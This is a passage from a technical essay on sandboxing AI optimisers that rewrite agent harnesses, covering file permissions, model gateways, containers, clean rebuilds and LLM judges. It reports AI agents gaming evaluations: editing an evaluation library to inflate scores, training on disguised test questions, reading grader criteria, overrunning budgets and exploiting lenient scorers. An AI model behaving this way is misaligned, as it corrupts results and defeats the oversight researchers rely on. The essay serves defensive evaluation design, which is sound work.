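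A company deploying the agent would change a few rows. It would replace the saved Wikipedia with the live site, because its customers ask about recent events, and it might add a search engine it has a contract with. It would also drop the grader, since nobody marks the agent's answers as customers' questions come in.

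## Which files may be read and changed

An allowlist controls what the optimiser and the agent can reach over a network, but it has no effect on files already on the machine, which may include the scoring code, test answers and access keys. File permissions, the remaining limit in $r$, determine what the optimiser may do with each file.

Operating systems have separate permissions for seeing a file's contents (read), changing them (write) and running the file as a program (execute). On Linux, deleting or replacing a file requires write permission for the folder, not for the file, so an optimiser that can write to a folder can usually replace a read-only file inside it. Python has to read a script to run it, so an optimiser that runs a Python scorer itself can also read the scorer and any answer file the scorer opens.

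### Four classes of file

The editable files are those of the harness, and the optimiser may read, change and run all of them. It also needs somewhere to keep its own working files. In one VeRO run on terminal tasks, for example, the optimiser wrote two scripts, totalling 294 lines, to analyse traces, and the finished agent never called them.

The optimiser should be able to read task descriptions, training examples and the traces of earlier runs, but not change them. Otherwise, it could raise the training score by deleting the hardest examples.

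The scorer should be run-only, meaning the optimiser can submit a version of the agent and get back a score but can't read the scorer's code. Execute permission alone can't achieve this, because anyone who can run a Python script can also read it, so a separate program with its own permissions has to run the scorer at the optimiser's request. VeRO's tool for this takes a saved version of the agent and a choice of tasks, runs the evaluation, stores the results and deducts the evaluation from the budget.

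Test tasks, reference answers and access keys should be hidden, so that the optimiser can neither read nor change them.

In the VeRO experiment without technical safeguards, Ursekar and colleagues told the optimiser to score the agent on the test set at the start and the end, using a script of its own. The same prompt contradicted this instruction by allowing evaluation only on training and validation tasks. The optimiser needed a readable test file to run the test, even though it was banned from looking at the file. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, it printed a test question with its answer to check the structure of the dataset. A judge model flagged four of the run's 258 messages for exposing test data, and two of them were the command and output of this check. Programmers often print a sample, so the first look may have been careless rather than deliberate, but the optimiser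 inspected more test questions later in the run. It could not have seen any of these questions if the test file had been hidden and another program had run the test.

### An example directory

Suppose the project folder of the shop agent looks like this:

| Path | Contents | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent/prompts/` | Instructions to the model | Editable | Most improvements start here |
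| `agent/tools/` | Code and descriptions of the agent's tools | Editable | A clearer tool prevents wrong calls |
| `agent/loop.py` | Control code | Editable | The optimiser may add checks, retries or memory |
| `notes/` | The optimiser's own scripts and plans | Editable | It needs working space outside the agent |
| `TASK.md` | Goal, rules and required output format | Readable, fixed | The optimiser must not redefine its task |
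| `policy.md` | The shop's rules on returns and refunds | Readable, fixed | The shop sets these rules |
| `config/model.yaml` | Model name, address and reasoning effort | Readable, fixed | A change here would be a model substitution or would buy extra computation |
| `uv.lock` | Exact versions of all permitted packages | Readable, fixed | Old versions of the agent must still run in the same way |
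| `data/train.jsonl` | 100 training tasks with answers | Readable, fixed | The optimiser learns from them |
| `runs/` | Traces and scores of earlier versions | Readable, fixed | Altered records would mislead later rounds and anyone checking the run |
| `shop_api/` | Connection to the order system | Run-only | Tools may use it but not bypass its checks |
| `eval/` | Scorer and 20 validation tasks | Run-only | The optimiser needs the score, not the means to change it |
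| `data/test.jsonl` | 115 test tasks with answers | Hidden | They measure the final result |
| `.env` | Access keys | Hidden | A key gives access to other models and services |

The returns policy is easy to misclassify because it appears in the agent's prompt like any other instruction. The optimiser may explain the policy better in `agent/prompts/`, but if it could edit the policy itself, it could produce an agent that pleases customers by giving refunds the shop doesn't allow.

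The table leaves out the folder where the version-control system Git stores past versions of the project. The optimiser needs this history to undo bad changes, but the history can also cause problems.

### The line that names the model

In many projects the model's name is in the control code, as it was in the small framework that Hu and colleagues gave their optimiser. Making the file that contains it read-only would protect the name, but it would also stop the optimiser from changing how the agent retries a failed call or decides to stop. Permissions that apply to whole files cannot protect the name while leaving the rest of the control code writable.

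The usual remedy is to move the setting out of the editable code, as `config/model.yaml` does in the example. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. The system sets the model's name, address and key before the agent runs, and the agent's files contain only a reference such as `${env.LLM_MODEL}`. Helper agents and any extra code that calls a model are supposed to use the same reference.

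Moving the name prevents accidental changes, but an optimiser can still delete the reference and type in another model's name. In Lin and colleagues' framework, the optimiser has to edit the agent's configuration file to register each new tool, and files of that type also hold the model settings. They describe the model configuration as read-only, but their prompt also forbids changing those fields, including the temperature, answer length and reasoning effort. The reason given in the prompt is that such changes "consistently cause broad, hard-to-diagnose regressions."

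The same study's results support protecting the reasoning effort setting from changes by the optimiser. The researchers optimised a harness for GPT-5.4 at high effort, where it scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the starting harness. At medium and at extra-high effort, the same harness gained only 2.3 points. They think the search had fitted the agent's step and time limits to the high setting. If the optimiser could also have changed the effort, it would have been hard to tell whether a gain came from the effort or the harness.

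Permissions can also apply to parts of a file. In VeRO's Resources Only configuration, developers mark the functions and classes that the optimiser may change, and a tool parses the code and edits only the marked parts. The line that names the model can stay unmarked in the same file. This works well for prompts and tool descriptions, but less well when the optimiser should be able to reorganise the whole control loop, because developers have to decide in advance which parts to mark.

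Another option is to leave the file editable and compare each new version's model settings with the original before evaluating it. However, comparing the text can miss a change, because a program can build a model name while it runs. The setting is safest when something outside the agent, such as a model gateway, also refuses requests for any other model.

### From one editable file to a whole codebase

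Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lets the agent edit a single file. The project isn't about harnesses: an AI agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent changes the program, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result has improved, and starts again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Only three files matter:

- `train.py` contains the model and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it.
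- `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the evaluation, and nobody changes it during the search.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which the human edits.

Karpathy's reasons for the single file are that it keeps the task manageable and makes changes easy to review. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode one byte of unseen text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{N \ln 2}$$

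$L$ is the model's total prediction error on the validation text, in natural-log units, and $N$ is the length of that text in bytes. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. A lower score is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens prevents a model from improving its score just by cutting the text into larger pieces.

The division into files is clear, but nothing enforces it. Karpathy's instructions tell users to start a coding agent in the folder and "disable all permissions", so the agent can write to all three files. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the code, points out that read-only access to `prepare.py` would not be enough, because the editable file, `train.py`, calls the evaluation function, prints the score and stops the training after five minutes. The agent could still change how `train.py` uses `prepare.py`. To prevent this, a program outside the agent's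 control would have to start and stop the training and calculate the score from the finished model.

According to the notes, the prompt is a sufficient safeguard, at least in this set-up with Claude. That may be true when a person reads the log each morning and can discard a suspicious result. But the prompt alone would be a weak safeguard for ranking optimisers, as VeRO's experiment without safeguards shows.

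VeRO makes much more of the code editable and uses software to protect the rest. Its rules match files by pattern, such as everything in a certain folder, and stop the optimiser from changing tests, reference solutions and evaluation code. The shell tool of VeRO's own coding agent can only list and find files, because an unrestricted shell could be used to bypass the rules for the file-editing tools.

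Lin and colleagues also let the optimiser change the whole harness, but they divide it into seven types of component, each with its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that intercepts the agent's calls to models and tools), skills (instructions that the agent loads when it needs them), helper agents and long-term memory. The optimiser records each change as a separate Git commit and predicts which tasks the change will fix. If the next round shows that the prediction was wrong, the system can undo that change and keep the others. The optimiser can read but not change the records of earlier runs, the code that logs the agent's actions and the code that checks its answers.

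In their prompt, a simple folder rule needs several exceptions. The optimiser may write only in the workspace folder, but it must save its list of predictions in the folder above. Within the workspace, it must not touch the short-term memory file, which the agent writes while it works. It may add to the original system prompt but not delete any of its rules, a restriction that ordinary read and write permissions can't express. PostTrainBench similarly requires optimisers to work in the current folder, except that they may use the store of downloaded models and datasets in the home folder.

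In ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the harness improved from 69.7% to 77.0% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Lin and colleagues then put individual components of the improved harness into the starting one:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% |
| With the new long-term memory only | 75.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% |
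| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| All changes together | 77.0% |

The new system prompt didn't help by itself, so the search might have found no gain if it had been allowed to edit only the prompt file. With 89 tasks, differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The final figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best version by its score on the same tasks that the optimiser had studied.

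Agents that edit their own code are the hardest case for file permissions, because the editable files include the optimiser's own program. Darwin Gödel Machine is one such agent. Ursekar and colleagues mention two others: the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2024, which improves its own code-improving program, and a coding agent by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), who found it hard to keep the improvements stable. Such an agent can rewrite the permission check if the check is part of its own code, so its permissions, budget and scorer have to be in a separate program that it cannot edit. This is simpler in Lin and colleagues' system, because the optimiser and the agent it improves have separate files, although they use the same model.

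### What agents did when the files were within reach

PostTrainBench left the evaluation script and the test data accessible and relied mainly on written rules. In an early version, OpenAI's Codex agent inflated its scores by changing the code of Inspect AI, the evaluation framework that the benchmark's script uses. The revised prompt by Rank and colleagues forbids changing the evaluation script and its templates, but a rule that named only those files would not cover Inspect AI, which is an installed package. To protect a scorer, a benchmark has to protect every library the scorer loads or run the final evaluation on a clean machine.

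In the extended evaluation of March 2026, the judge raised 23 contamination flags against five agents. Some agents trained directly on the benchmark's questions. Others included test questions among examples they described as invented, wrote new examples based on the questions their model had failed, or used public data that contained test material. In one case Claude Opus 4.6 made superficial changes to copied problems, apparently to disguise them.

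Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. That is one run in seven if each flag belongs to a different run, but eight of those flags concerned HumanEval. Opus had 12 HumanEval runs, three for each base model, and none of its runs with SmolLM3 received a flag. So as many as eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other base models were contaminated.

Apart from Opus, the agents don't fit the connection that Rank and colleagues see between ability and rule-breaking. They see it because Opus performed best and had the most flags, but Opus also had three times as many runs as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5, so its higher count doesn't establish a higher rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, and GPT-5.3 Codex had only one that the researchers considered substantive. Kimi and MiniMax scored less than half as much as Opus, and both broke the rule, Kimi on four different benchmarks.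 The judge can flag runs wrongly and can also miss violations, and it would probably miss a well-disguised copy. The abstract of the later version, presented at ICML, still lists training on the test set among the agents' failures.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) provides a more controlled test of file protections, on three machine-learning tasks with two language models. When every file was editable, scripted attacks succeeded in changing the scorer and in training on held-out data. Each protection alone stopped only one of these attacks, and the combination stopped both. When agents worked on the tasks without an attack script, they tried to tamper with the scorer in about half of the runs, and locking it stopped this. This rate isn't comparable with the PostTrainBench flags, which count contaminated training data. The results support treating the scorer and the test data as separate classes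 of files, since locking the scorer doesn't hide the answers.

### Reading test questions without training on them

PostTrainBench allows optimisers to look at test questions as long as they don't use them in training. The judge's instructions also forbid training on the questions paired with different answers, or on the answers alone, and unclear cases count as violations. An optimiser that starts without training data has a legitimate reason to look, because it needs to know what kind of question the model will face.

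An optimiser can't easily set aside what it has read. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent analyses individual failed test questions and then writes training examples to address them, even if it copies nothing. The judge's instructions don't describe this case. They permit viewing the questions and using similar data that doesn't overlap with the test, so an optimiser could follow each instruction and still produce training data aimed at particular test questions.

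The argument for hiding the questions is even stronger when the optimiser edits a harness, because it writes the prompts itself and can put anything it has learnt from a test question straight into the agent. Hiding only the answers isn't enough, since a strong optimiser can often work them out. When a study provides training examples in the same format, they meet any legitimate need to see questions just as well, so I see no good reason to make the test questions readable.

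### Studying the scorer

An agent can fail a task because it writes "The answer is B" when the scorer accepts only the letter. An optimiser can discover this quickly by reading the scorer's code. In VeRO's experiment without technical safeguards, the prompt told the optimiser to inspect the evaluation code so that it could call the functions correctly. The judge's instructions allowed the optimiser to read that code but not edit it.

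Whether reading the scorer's files is harmless depends on how the scorer works. For multiple-choice questions, the code may reveal little more than the expected format if the answers are in another file. For health advice or writing, the files can contain the criteria for a good answer, which makes them close to an answer key. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files for PostTrainBench's health test, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues classify this as a contamination strategy.

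A better solution is to state the output format in the task description and provide a small checker that reports only whether an answer has the right format. The scorer can then stay run-only.

An optimiser can still learn a lot about the scorer from the results it receives. Lin and colleagues forbid reconstructing test cases from traces, but one of their optimiser's useful edits makes the agent check its work before finishing, against the same kind of conditions the evaluator uses. In a task to recover a damaged database, a failed attempt had only counted the recovered entries, whereas the evaluator compared every field. Learning to check the fields is legitimate, because the task requires them to be correct and the habit is useful elsewhere, but writing this database's correct values into the agent would be cheating. File permissions can't allow the first edit while blocking the second,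 so someone has to read the changes or test the agent on new tasks.

### Old versions that contain answers

Git keeps every committed version of a project, so deleting a file doesn't remove it from the history. Suppose a developer committed the shop agent's test answers and deleted them a week later. A rule that hides `data/test.jsonl` may not hide the old copy in Git's storage, and an optimiser that looks through past versions to see how a tool used to work could come across the answers. In benchmarks made from real software faults, the repository may even contain later versions in which the developers fixed the fault.

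The optimiser should have a new repository whose first version is the starting agent, so that it can restore anything it has written itself but nothing from before the search. The scorer should be in a different repository, because restoring an old version of the whole project would otherwise restore an old version of the scorer too. Copies of the answers can also remain in logs, caches and backup files, so researchers should search the whole machine for a few distinctive test questions before they start.

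Removing files from the machine doesn't help if the agent can find the same material online. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the loophole that agents use most often is finding solutions on the internet. For a public benchmark, the list of permitted services therefore also needs to block access to online copies of the hidden files.

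## How the restrictions are enforced in software

Software or a person must enforce model lists, allowlists and file permissions, and seven layers of enforcement are available: written rules, checks on each proposed edit, hooks around the optimiser's tools, containers, a model gateway, a scorer that rebuilds the agent, and a review by a language model after the run. Most systems use only some of these. PostTrainBench relies mainly on written rules and a review, while VeRO controls the tools the optimiser works through.

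### Written rules

A written rule is a sentence in the optimiser's prompt, such as "do not change the underlying model". It takes almost no effort to add, and it can set limits that file permissions can't, such as a ban on writing the answer to one particular task into the agent's instructions. It also prevents accidental violations. For example, the full model name in PostTrainBench's prompt kept Claude from using the wrong model. But a written rule works only if the optimiser remembers it, reads it correctly and follows it.

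Ursekar and colleagues tested this layer alone in the experiment without technical safeguards. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the GPQA agent and gave it an unrestricted shell. GPT-5.4 then checked each of its messages against a list of prohibited actions and flagged ten messages. Four concerned the test questions that the optimiser had printed, and six concerned the evaluation budget.

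The optimiser had a budget of eight evaluations on the training tasks. It tested five versions of the agent in one round and five in the next, with one version in both. It later counted these as nine evaluations and noted that they fitted the budget if the repeated version counted as "shared". This is wrong, because there were nine different versions even with the repeated one counted once. All six flags refer to this one overrun, which the optimiser restated in later messages, so ten flags don't mean ten separate offences.

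The judge missed what may be a more serious problem. The optimiser had already run one version on the test set, where it scored 62%, and it planned to run a second version there to see whether it did better. That would make the test set part of the search. Suppose the two versions are equally good, with a true score of $p = 0.62$, and the errors in their scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ on the 100 test tasks are independent. Picking the higher score then overstates the agent's quality by

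$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, s_2)] - p \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100}} \approx 0.027$$

on average. The real bias would be smaller, because both versions face the same questions, but 2.7 points is about half of what VeRO's best configuration gained on GPQA. The judge's instructions allowed evaluations on any set of tasks as long as the optimiser looked only at overall scores.

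This run shows that a capable optimiser may break a rule it has just restated. It isn't enough to estimate how often optimisers break written rules or how much VeRO's controls help, because it was a single run with a partly contradictory prompt, and the researchers didn't put a run with those controls through the same judge. Dreadnode, an AI security company, found that stricter instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

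### Checks on each proposed edit

Before anyone pays to evaluate a new version of the agent, software can compare it with the version it came from. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with strict checks of this kind. The agent mostly searches for better solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and engineering, but it can also rewrite its own harness.

Ganesan divides the system into a "genome", which the agent may edit, and a kernel, which it can't write to. The genome contains the prompts, tools and stored lessons. The kernel contains the scorers, version history, budget controls and the code that chooses between models. Anything the agent might have a good reason to change belongs in the genome, and anything that would let it change its own score belongs in the kernel.

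When the agent proposes a new harness, the kernel first compares the files. It rejects the proposal if any kernel file differs by even one byte, or if the edit touches more than 12 files. It then runs the new harness on two sets of tasks, one that the agent can learn from and one held out, and accepts it only if

$$s^{\text{new}}_{\text{in}} \geq s^{\text{old}}_{\text{in}} - 0.03, \qquad s^{\text{new}}_{\text{out}} \geq s^{\text{old}}_{\text{out}} - 0.03, \qquad c^{\text{new}} \leq 1.5\, c^{\text{old}}$$

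where $s$ is the average score on each set and $c$ is the cost. The allowance of 0.03 keeps random variation from blocking a good edit. In Ganesan's experiments, only one self-written change went through this test. It raised the first score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the second at 1.000, but it cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it.

Small losses can accumulate under such a rule. If each accepted version may score 0.03 less than the one before, ten accepted edits could lower the score by 0.3. Also comparing every candidate with the original harness would prevent this.

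The kernel also holds back any change that gains more than 0.3 until a person reviews it, because a sudden jump may come from a faulty scorer. This threshold would detect model substitution poorly. VeRO's best version of the shop agent gained 0.34 with the permitted model and would have gone to a reviewer, whereas a switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.21 and would have passed without review.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds the condition that validation tasks must run the code that the edit changed. If an optimiser adds a procedure for lost parcels and no validation task involves a lost parcel, an unchanged score provides no evidence about the edit's effect. The paper also describes a system in which a language model rejects rules that apply only to particular tasks, which file permissions can't do.

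Later layers have to check what the agent does when it runs, which a comparison of files can't fully show.

**Permissions of edited agents.** An edited agent may not gain wider permissions than its parent, the version it came from. If $R(\mathbf{A})$ is the set of files, services and models that agent $\mathbf{A}$ may use, the rule is

$$R(\mathbf{A}_{t+1}) \subseteq R(\mathbf{A}_t), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad R(\mathbf{A}_t) \subseteq R(\mathbf{A}_0) \text{ for every } t$$

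No later version can have more access than the starting agent, so this rule can't drift the way the allowance of 0.03 can. The rule matters most for agents that edit themselves. Without it, one edit could give the agent write access to its settings file, and the next version could use that access to change the model.

The rule is based on what an agent has permission to use. If a starting agent may consult Wikipedia but its code never does, an optimiser can add a Wikipedia search without breaking the rule. Applied strictly, the rule also prevents a version that gives up a permission from passing it on to later versions. If giving it up was a mistake, the optimiser has to go back to an earlier version or ask a person to restore the permission.

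### VeRO's hooks and controlled tools

A hook is code that runs automatically before or after an action. It can block the action beforehand or record what happened afterwards. VeRO needs hooks because it works with different coding agents. Ursekar and colleagues wrote the tools for VeRO's own small agent, so they could build the checks into them. Claude Code comes with its own file editor, shell and web search, so they attached hooks to it and also gave it VeRO's tools for evaluations and data.

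A Git worktree is an extra working folder connected to the same repository. It allows VeRO to evaluate one version of the agent in one folder while the optimiser edits another version in a different folder. A hook automatically commits every file change, so a forbidden edit stays in the history even if the optimiser undoes it or returns to an earlier version before the final submission. The commits don't block anything, but they let researchers find out exactly when something changed. In three runs on the terminal tasks, the optimisers made 7, 11 and 15 commits.

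VeRO applies pattern-based file rules whenever the optimiser uses a file tool. The rules are simple to apply in VeRO's own agent because each of its tools does one kind of thing and its shell is restricted. A full shell is much harder to supervise with hooks, since a single command can read, change and run several files.

The optimiser sees task data through a dataset viewer, which shows samples only from the permitted sets. It can query a database of earlier scores, errors and traces through a second viewer, so it has no reason to open the underlying files.

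For the terminal tasks, Ursekar and colleagues also tried writing the same information to files in the optimiser's working folder. Files are convenient for an optimiser that writes its own analysis scripts, as one did in that study. But a viewer can refuse each improper request, whereas with files, someone has to make sure before the search begins that they contain nothing the optimiser shouldn't see. The terminal study had no separate test set, so its files couldn't leak one.

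An optimiser can obtain an official score only through the gated experiment runner, which keeps count and rejects any request that would exceed the budget. In the experiment without safeguards, the optimiser kept its own count and got it wrong. The runner accepts only committed versions, so researchers can inspect and rerun the version behind every score.

VeRO's controls didn't cover one of the eight configurations in the main study, unmodified Claude Code, which had to run the target agent from the shell and read the output itself. Ursekar and colleagues' blog post describes it as working "with the full dataset and a budgeted API key". A spending limit on a key caps the total cost but not the number of evaluations, and access to the full dataset gave this optimiser an opportunity that the others didn't have. That access doesn't seem to have helped, as the configuration averaged 0.53 over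 the five tasks, compared with 0.55 for Claude Code with VeRO's tools and 0.61 for VeRO's own agent in its Default version. The difference in conditions still weakens the comparison.

Ursekar and colleagues require VeRO to prevent changes to the target model, but they describe no mechanism for this. VeRO's five main components handle versions, data, files, results and evaluations. The overview in their code repository lists the parts that run the search, the agents, the evaluator, the tools and the traces, but it does not describe any of them as checking a model's name.

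Protecting the file or line that contains the model's name wouldn't be enough in the Default configuration, because the optimiser can write new code that calls a model directly. In the experiment without safeguards, the only protection was the sentence in the prompt. The judge would probably have allowed a change of model, because its list of violations didn't include one and its instructions let the optimiser edit any file outside the evaluation code.

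The best-known formal statement of a restricted search space therefore has no documented safeguard for its most important limit, although this does not suggest that optimisers in the main study changed the model. Adding a safeguard should be feasible. For their follow-up study, the researchers put other target models into the saved agents, and the same procedure could put the permitted model into every version before an evaluation.

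### Containers

A container is a closed-off environment with its own files, processes and network settings. The same limits apply to every program inside it, whichever tool or command the optimiser uses.

VeRO runs each evaluation in an isolated subprocess, which keeps a crash or leftover data from affecting the next one but doesn't by itself limit which files the program can open. Ganesan uses stricter isolation, starting a fresh container for every agent run and every scoring. Network access is off by default, and the agent can't change the system files. The scorers, hidden data, kernel code and access keys aren't in the agent's container. Leaving them out is safer than making them unreadable, because a mistake in the permissions can't then expose them.

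A network rule has to make exceptions, since most agents need a model and perhaps a few other services. According to NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file*, the company's NemoClaw software keeps these exceptions in a single text file. The file lists the folders an agent may read or write, the addresses each program may contact and the kinds of request it may send. Engineers can review changes to this file as they would changes to code. A program could also compare the file for a new version of an agent with its parent's file, and reject the new file if it grants more access.

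Containers can stop legitimate work if their settings are wrong. One of Ganesan's scoring containers had a fixed 2 GB memory limit and shut down a valid evaluation that needed more. The kernel now sets the limit separately for each task. In an optimisation study, an error like this could look like the agent's failure, so the log should record whether the agent failed or the container stopped it.

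A container can't remove information that is already in the optimiser's model. If a public benchmark's questions and answers were in that model's training data, the optimiser may be able to write some of them into the agent without opening a file or visiting a website. Only new or unpublished tasks prevent this.

### The model gateway

A model gateway can tell apart models that share an address, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, because it reads each request. The agent has a temporary key that works only at the gateway, and each call goes through these steps:

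1. The agent sends the request and its temporary key to the gateway.
2. The gateway looks up which models, options and spending the key allows.
3. If the request complies, the gateway replaces the temporary key with the real one and forwards the request to the provider. If not, it returns an error.
4. It records the model, the number of tokens and the result.

Reviewers can't easily confirm by reading code that an agent will call only permitted models, because it may call a forbidden one only under unusual conditions. The gateway refuses such a request whenever it occurs, so no one has to predict those conditions.

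The optimiser, the target agent and the grader should have separate keys, so that the target agent's key works only for GPT-4.1 mini while the optimiser uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the same gateway. The gateway can also fix the reasoning effort, turn off a provider's built-in web search and replace an undated model name with a dated one. Its log records computation independently of the agent's own traces.

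VeRO's code can already reach models through LiteLLM, which gives programs a common interface to many providers. A check there would cover every request that goes through LiteLLM, whichever part of the agent sent it.

Software can also enforce spending limits. Ganesan's system checks an agent's cost before every model call and ends the run once the cost reaches the limit, which is $4 by default. Ganesan added the limit after one run used 2.1 million tokens and cost $7.15, pushing a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. A run can still go slightly over the limit because the exact cost of a call isn't known until the call finishes.

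A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it, so the container has to block every other route to a model. The gateway also can't detect a small model stored among the agent's own files, since running that model requires no request. Limits on the submission's size and packages reduce this risk. The gateway can't detect a model inside an approved outside service either, so the allowlist of services still matters.

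PostTrainBench needs a different safeguard because its submissions are models. One check that would take little compute is to compare the submitted weights with those of the forbidden tuned versions. This would have caught Kimi K2.5's submission, without anyone interpreting its code, if that submission left the weights of Alibaba's model unchanged. The comparison wouldn't prove that an optimiser had trained an altered model properly, so the researchers would still need to inspect the training record.

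### Rebuilding the agent before scoring it

By the end of a search, the optimiser's machine may contain altered packages, temporary files and programs that are still running. A safe scorer therefore copies only the editable files from the saved version of the agent into a clean container, and installs the packages from the original lockfile. It then supplies the model's name, address, settings and temporary key itself, whatever the agent's files specify.

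A clean rebuild would have made the Codex agent's change to PostTrainBench's evaluation framework harmless, because the scorer would have used an unaltered copy.

VeRO's saved versions and lockfiles provide part of this design. NVIDIA's Nemo-Skills, a toolkit that includes evaluations of coding agents, uses the latest version of the agent framework by default but lets researchers pin an exact one. It also overrides certain settings in the agent's configuration file. The same approach would work for the model's name.

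The agent's answers should be moved out of the container before grading. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's environment, so that the optimiser can't change the scorer or invent records of success. In the Infinity Machine, the kernel records tool calls itself instead of relying on an agent's account of what it ran.

A protected scorer can still reward the wrong thing. Ganesan reports four occasions on which agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within a single iteration of the search. In one, the task was to build the smallest possible neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, with the score based on the number of parameters. An agent "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. When Ganesan changed the scorer to include such constants, the parameter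 count was five.

Two of the verifiers, the programs that check solutions, stayed exploitable for a full iteration before Ganesan fixed them. Across the fourteen main problems, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat their starting solution, but eight of those 39 gained some or all of their improvement from scorer errors that he later corrected. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape a container, though he didn't search the logs systematically. In the incidents he did find, the agents submitted permitted files without breaching access limits, but the scorer rated the files too highly.

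Ganesan recommends using hidden test data and testing the scorer adversarially with known good solutions, deliberately bad ones and an independent reviewer. In the system's fully autonomous mode, an agent writes the verifier, and the kernel runs it on at least four cases with known outcomes. A second agent then tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the kernel tests each one. After the search, a third agent checks the result without seeing the verifier.

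These checks partly worked. In three autonomous runs, the verifiers withstood 18 to 24 attempted exploits each, and an audit rejected a task because the record it cited was out of date. But in one run the score was reversed, so worse solutions scored higher, and none of the checks detected this. They tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked valid solutions correctly.

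Researchers can test the scorer before an optimisation study begins. For the shop agent, they could score the starting harness on GPT-4.1 mini, the same harness on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a dummy agent that gives every customer the same reply. If the dummy doesn't come last, something is wrong with the scorer.

### The LLM judge

Identifying most of the remaining violations requires judging what a text means, such as whether a training example is a disguised test question, or whether a rule in a prompt is general advice or a memorised answer. Reading every run takes a person a long time, so researchers often use a language model instead.

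The judge that Rank and colleagues use in PostTrainBench can make two kinds of error. A missed violation leaves an inflated score in the ranking, and a false accusation replaces an honest score with the base model's. Both can be large enough to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average BFCL score from 1.5 to 75.9. BFCL has a weight of 0.0746 and is spread over four base models, so wrongly cancelling one average run would lower the overall score by

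$$0.0746 \times \frac{75.9 - 1.5}{4} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

if the optimiser had run each job only once. With three runs per job, the loss falls to about 0.5 points. By comparison, one undetected model substitution is worth about 1.6 points when each job has a single run.

If violations are rare, many of the flags raised by even a fairly accurate judge will be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs break a rule, and the judge catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the 90 runs that don't. It will raise about 12.5 flags, of which 4.5, or more than a third, are wrong. These rates are invented, but they show why a person should check each flag before it changes a score. The March evaluation of PostTrainBench had 23 contamination flags, few enough for a person to check.

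A judge's findings also depend on how much of the run it reads at once. The VeRO judge assessed messages one at a time, so it flagged the same budget overrun six times. A judge that reads a whole run can connect an early look at a test question with a prompt written hours later, but it has to find both in a very long record. It seems sensible to use both methods and to give the judge a list of facts that software can establish, such as which files the optimiser opened and which datasets it downloaded.

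Agents often disclose their violations. In two of Ganesan's four incidents, the agents described the exploit in their notes or final messages before he noticed it in the scores. Kimi K2.5 likewise explained its model substitution in a code comment. Reading what agents write is therefore an easy way to find violations, but those that agents tried to hide are probably under-represented among the known cases.

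A judge can enforce only the rules in its instructions. VeRO's judge had no rule about changing the target model, and PostTrainBench's judge has no separate verdict on misuse of the OpenAI key. Before a study starts, researchers should identify the software check or judge instruction that covers each written rule.

### One submission through all the layers

The following pseudocode combines the layers for an agent that runs on GPT-4.1 mini. `P` is the list of permitted models and `B` is the evaluation budget.

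```
tell the optimiser the rules                       # written rule

whenever the optimiser uses a tool:                # hooks
    refuse if the file rules forbid the action
    carry it out inside the optimiser's container
    commit any changed file

submit(version, tasks):
    parent = the version it came from              # edit checks
    refuse if a protected file has changed
    refuse if access(version) exceeds access(parent)
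    refuse if tasks include hidden test tasks
    refuse if evaluations_used >= B
    evaluations_used += 1

    box = new container, network to gateway only   # container
    key = gateway key for models in P              # model gateway

    copy the agent's editable files into box       # clean rebuild
    install packages from the original lockfile
    set model = "GPT-4.1 mini", dated version
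    answers = run the agent in box on tasks, using key
    score = mark answers outside box
    save the score, traces and gateway log
    return score and permitted traces

after the search:
    best = version with the highest validation score
    final = rebuild best and score it on the test tasks
    verdict = LLM judge reads edits, traces and logs
    a person reviews any violation before publishing final
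```

The final test uses the same clean rebuild, but the researchers start it and don't give the optimiser the result. For a shop agent whose tools need the order system, the container would also allow a connection to a simulated copy of that system.

Suppose the optimiser improves the agent's returns tool and, in the same version, adds a line to `agent/loop.py` that sends difficult questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The file check passes, because the optimiser is allowed to edit `loop.py`. The rebuild sets the main model to GPT-4.1 mini, but the new line ignores that setting. When the first difficult question arrives, the gateway rejects the request, because the agent's key doesn't cover Claude.

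The system could count that task as failed and continue, or stop the evaluation immediately. Stopping saves money, which matters when a full evaluation costs $180, as it did for VeRO's terminal tasks. It also prevents the optimiser from mistaking a refused request for a weakness in the returns tool. The error message should identify the broken rule so the optimiser can remove the call to Claude, keep the improved tool and submit again.

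## What the restrictions cost, and when to loosen them

A rule that blocks cheating also blocks some legitimate improvements. The size of that loss depends on the task, the model and how long the agent will stay in use.

### Prompts only or the whole program

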